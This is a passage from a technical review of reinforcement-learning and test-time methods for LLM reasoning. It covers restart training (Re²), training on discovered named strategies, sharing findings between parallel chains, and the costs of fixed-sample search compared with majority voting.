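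This stopping rule does not penalize token use, so a model trained with it will restart for even a tiny improvement in its chances of success, however long the new attempt takes.

Training raised the share of responses containing a request to restart from 0.5% to more than 30%. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared Re² with DAPO on five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using about the same number of training tokens. Re² scored 2.7 to 5.8 points higher on average over five tests. Generating its rollouts took 11% longer because the model had to write the openings before continuing them.

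That comparison didn't give the methods equal computation at test time, because the Re² models could restart until they gave an answer. When Re² and DAPO had the same number of samples, with restarts counted as samples, Re² did better under majority voting only with more than about 64 samples. With few samples, it could do worse, because many of its samples contained no answer. On AIME 2025, with computation measured in total tokens, Re² made better use of extra computation than GRPO and two methods designed to save tokens.

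Restarting helped most on problems that the model solved only some of the time. On one group of problems, DAPO was right 51.2% of the time and Re² 81.7%. On problems that the original model never solved, Re² almost always restarted, and neither method found the answer.

This pattern makes sense because a restart doesn't change how the model chooses an approach. Suppose a model uses its default approach, which can't solve the problem, 95% of the time, and otherwise uses an alternative that works half the time. Each fresh attempt then has a 2.5% chance of success, and five attempts have about a 12% chance of at least one success. Using the alternative deliberately would give the model a 50% chance on the first attempt. Restarts and the longer searches that *e3* and Toggle allow are more useful if something also changes the approach.

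### Training with named strategies

Strategy switching makes that change directly. In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's solutions by its internal activity during each one. They found seven candidate strategies and kept the five that a short written instruction could reliably trigger: solving in steps, setting up equations, applying a formula, working backward, and considering how the solution would change if one condition were different.

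For each training problem, the model makes two rollouts with each instruction and two with none, or 12 in all. The method then adds an average of 10 more where they are most likely to produce the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs.

Suppose the method's initial estimate of a strategy's success rate is 30% and both test rollouts fail. The initial estimate counts as four rollouts, so the new estimate is (4 × 0.3 + 0)/(4 + 2), or 20%. If the initial estimate had been 10%, the new one would be about 7%, and the next rollout would go to the first strategy instead. A group that contains both a success and a failure gets no more rollouts.

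The method also trains the model to write the successful solutions when given the problem without the instruction, correcting for how much the instruction changed their probability. It separately keeps the model responsive to the instructions, because ordinary RLVR can make a model stop responding to a strategy's instruction before it has learned to use that strategy unprompted.

The most useful baseline replaces the five discovered strategies with five general instructions, such as planning first or looking for an analogy. The researchers gave every method 22 rollouts per problem. They then tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without instructions, on problems that the original model had failed 16 times out of 16:

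| Training method | Recovered problems | Average on mathematics tests | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17% | 34.6% | 37.4% |
| General instructions | 19% | 34.9% | 40.3% |
| Discovered strategies | 26% | 36.9% | 40.7% |

On mathematics, general instructions helped little, so most of the gain came from the choice of strategies and the rest of the method. On the other tests, which covered science, general knowledge and everyday inference, general instructions produced nearly the whole gain. Of the problems that the full method recovered, the model first solved 73% with a strategy other than the original model's default, which is good evidence that the search widened.

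GRPO was a weak baseline here, since it improved the mathematics average by only 0.7 points over the untrained model. The results also depended on the set of strategies in a way that is hard to explain. Training with two strategies gave a lower mathematics average (34.6%) than training with one (35.3%) or three (36.1%). Cui, Long and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

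### Sharing findings between chains

Parallel chains often do the same work. ParaThinker's lines of reasoning stay separate until the model merges them, so one line can repeat what another has already worked out. In *Share More, Search Less*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tracked the intermediate findings in 64 chains on the same problem and found that, as the chains went on, they increasingly repeated findings from other chains.

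Collaborative parallel thinking is a method that needs no training. After every 2,048 tokens, the model extracts short findings from each chain of reasoning, such as a constraint or a counterexample. A separate program removes findings that closely resemble ones already in a shared pool. All the chains can then read a selection from the pool, up to 512 entries, while each keeps its own reasoning.

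The chains first work alone. Sharing begins when the rate of new findings drops below 40% of its initial level and ends when it drops below 10%. The start matters a good deal, as these results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking with 64 chains show:

| Sharing begins when new findings fall below | HMMT 2024, accuracy per chain | HMMT 2025, accuracy per chain | Tokens per problem, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of initial rate | 53.1% | 63.4% | 1.43 million |
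| 60% | 56.7% | 66.2% | 1.45 million |
| 40% | 58.4% | 66.8% | 1.57 million |
| 30% | 53.9% | 59.7% | 1.62 million |

Sharing too early probably draws the chains towards the same ideas before they have explored alternatives, while sharing too late leaves them less time to use each other's findings. The researchers tested these settings on the same competitions they used for their main results, so 40% may not be the best threshold elsewhere.

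On competition mathematics, the method reached higher accuracy than independent sampling in the same amount of time, including the time spent extracting and sharing findings. This held for models of 4 and 30 billion parameters. The result is better evidence that the method reduces wasted work than that it widens the range of approaches. The chains are also no longer independent. If one shares a false finding, all the others can build on it, so a majority vote among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

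### When extra search isn't worth buying

A fixed number of samples per problem wastes computation when problems differ in difficulty, an effect known as the overscaling curse. Suppose a user wants at least a 95% chance of finding a right answer to each of three problems. The model solves the first in 90% of attempts, the second in 5% and the third never. The first needs 2 samples, the second needs 59, and no number is enough for the third. Drawing 59 samples for each problem uses 177 in total, of which 116 are wasted.

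With a perfect verifier, the user could stop at the first right answer. That would take about 79 samples on average, but 59 of them would still go to the impossible problem. Without a verifier, the user could stop once several samples agree, but the samples may agree only because the model has a strong default.

Wider search can also produce right answers that nobody recognises. If a model gives the right answer in 10% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 60%, its pass@64 is 99.9%, but a majority vote over 64 samples will almost always choose the wrong answer. A method that raised the right answer's share from 1% to 10% would greatly improve pass@64 without helping a user who relies on the majority vote.

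Someone who takes the first answer gets no direct benefit from higher coverage, and with pass@k training would lose accuracy.
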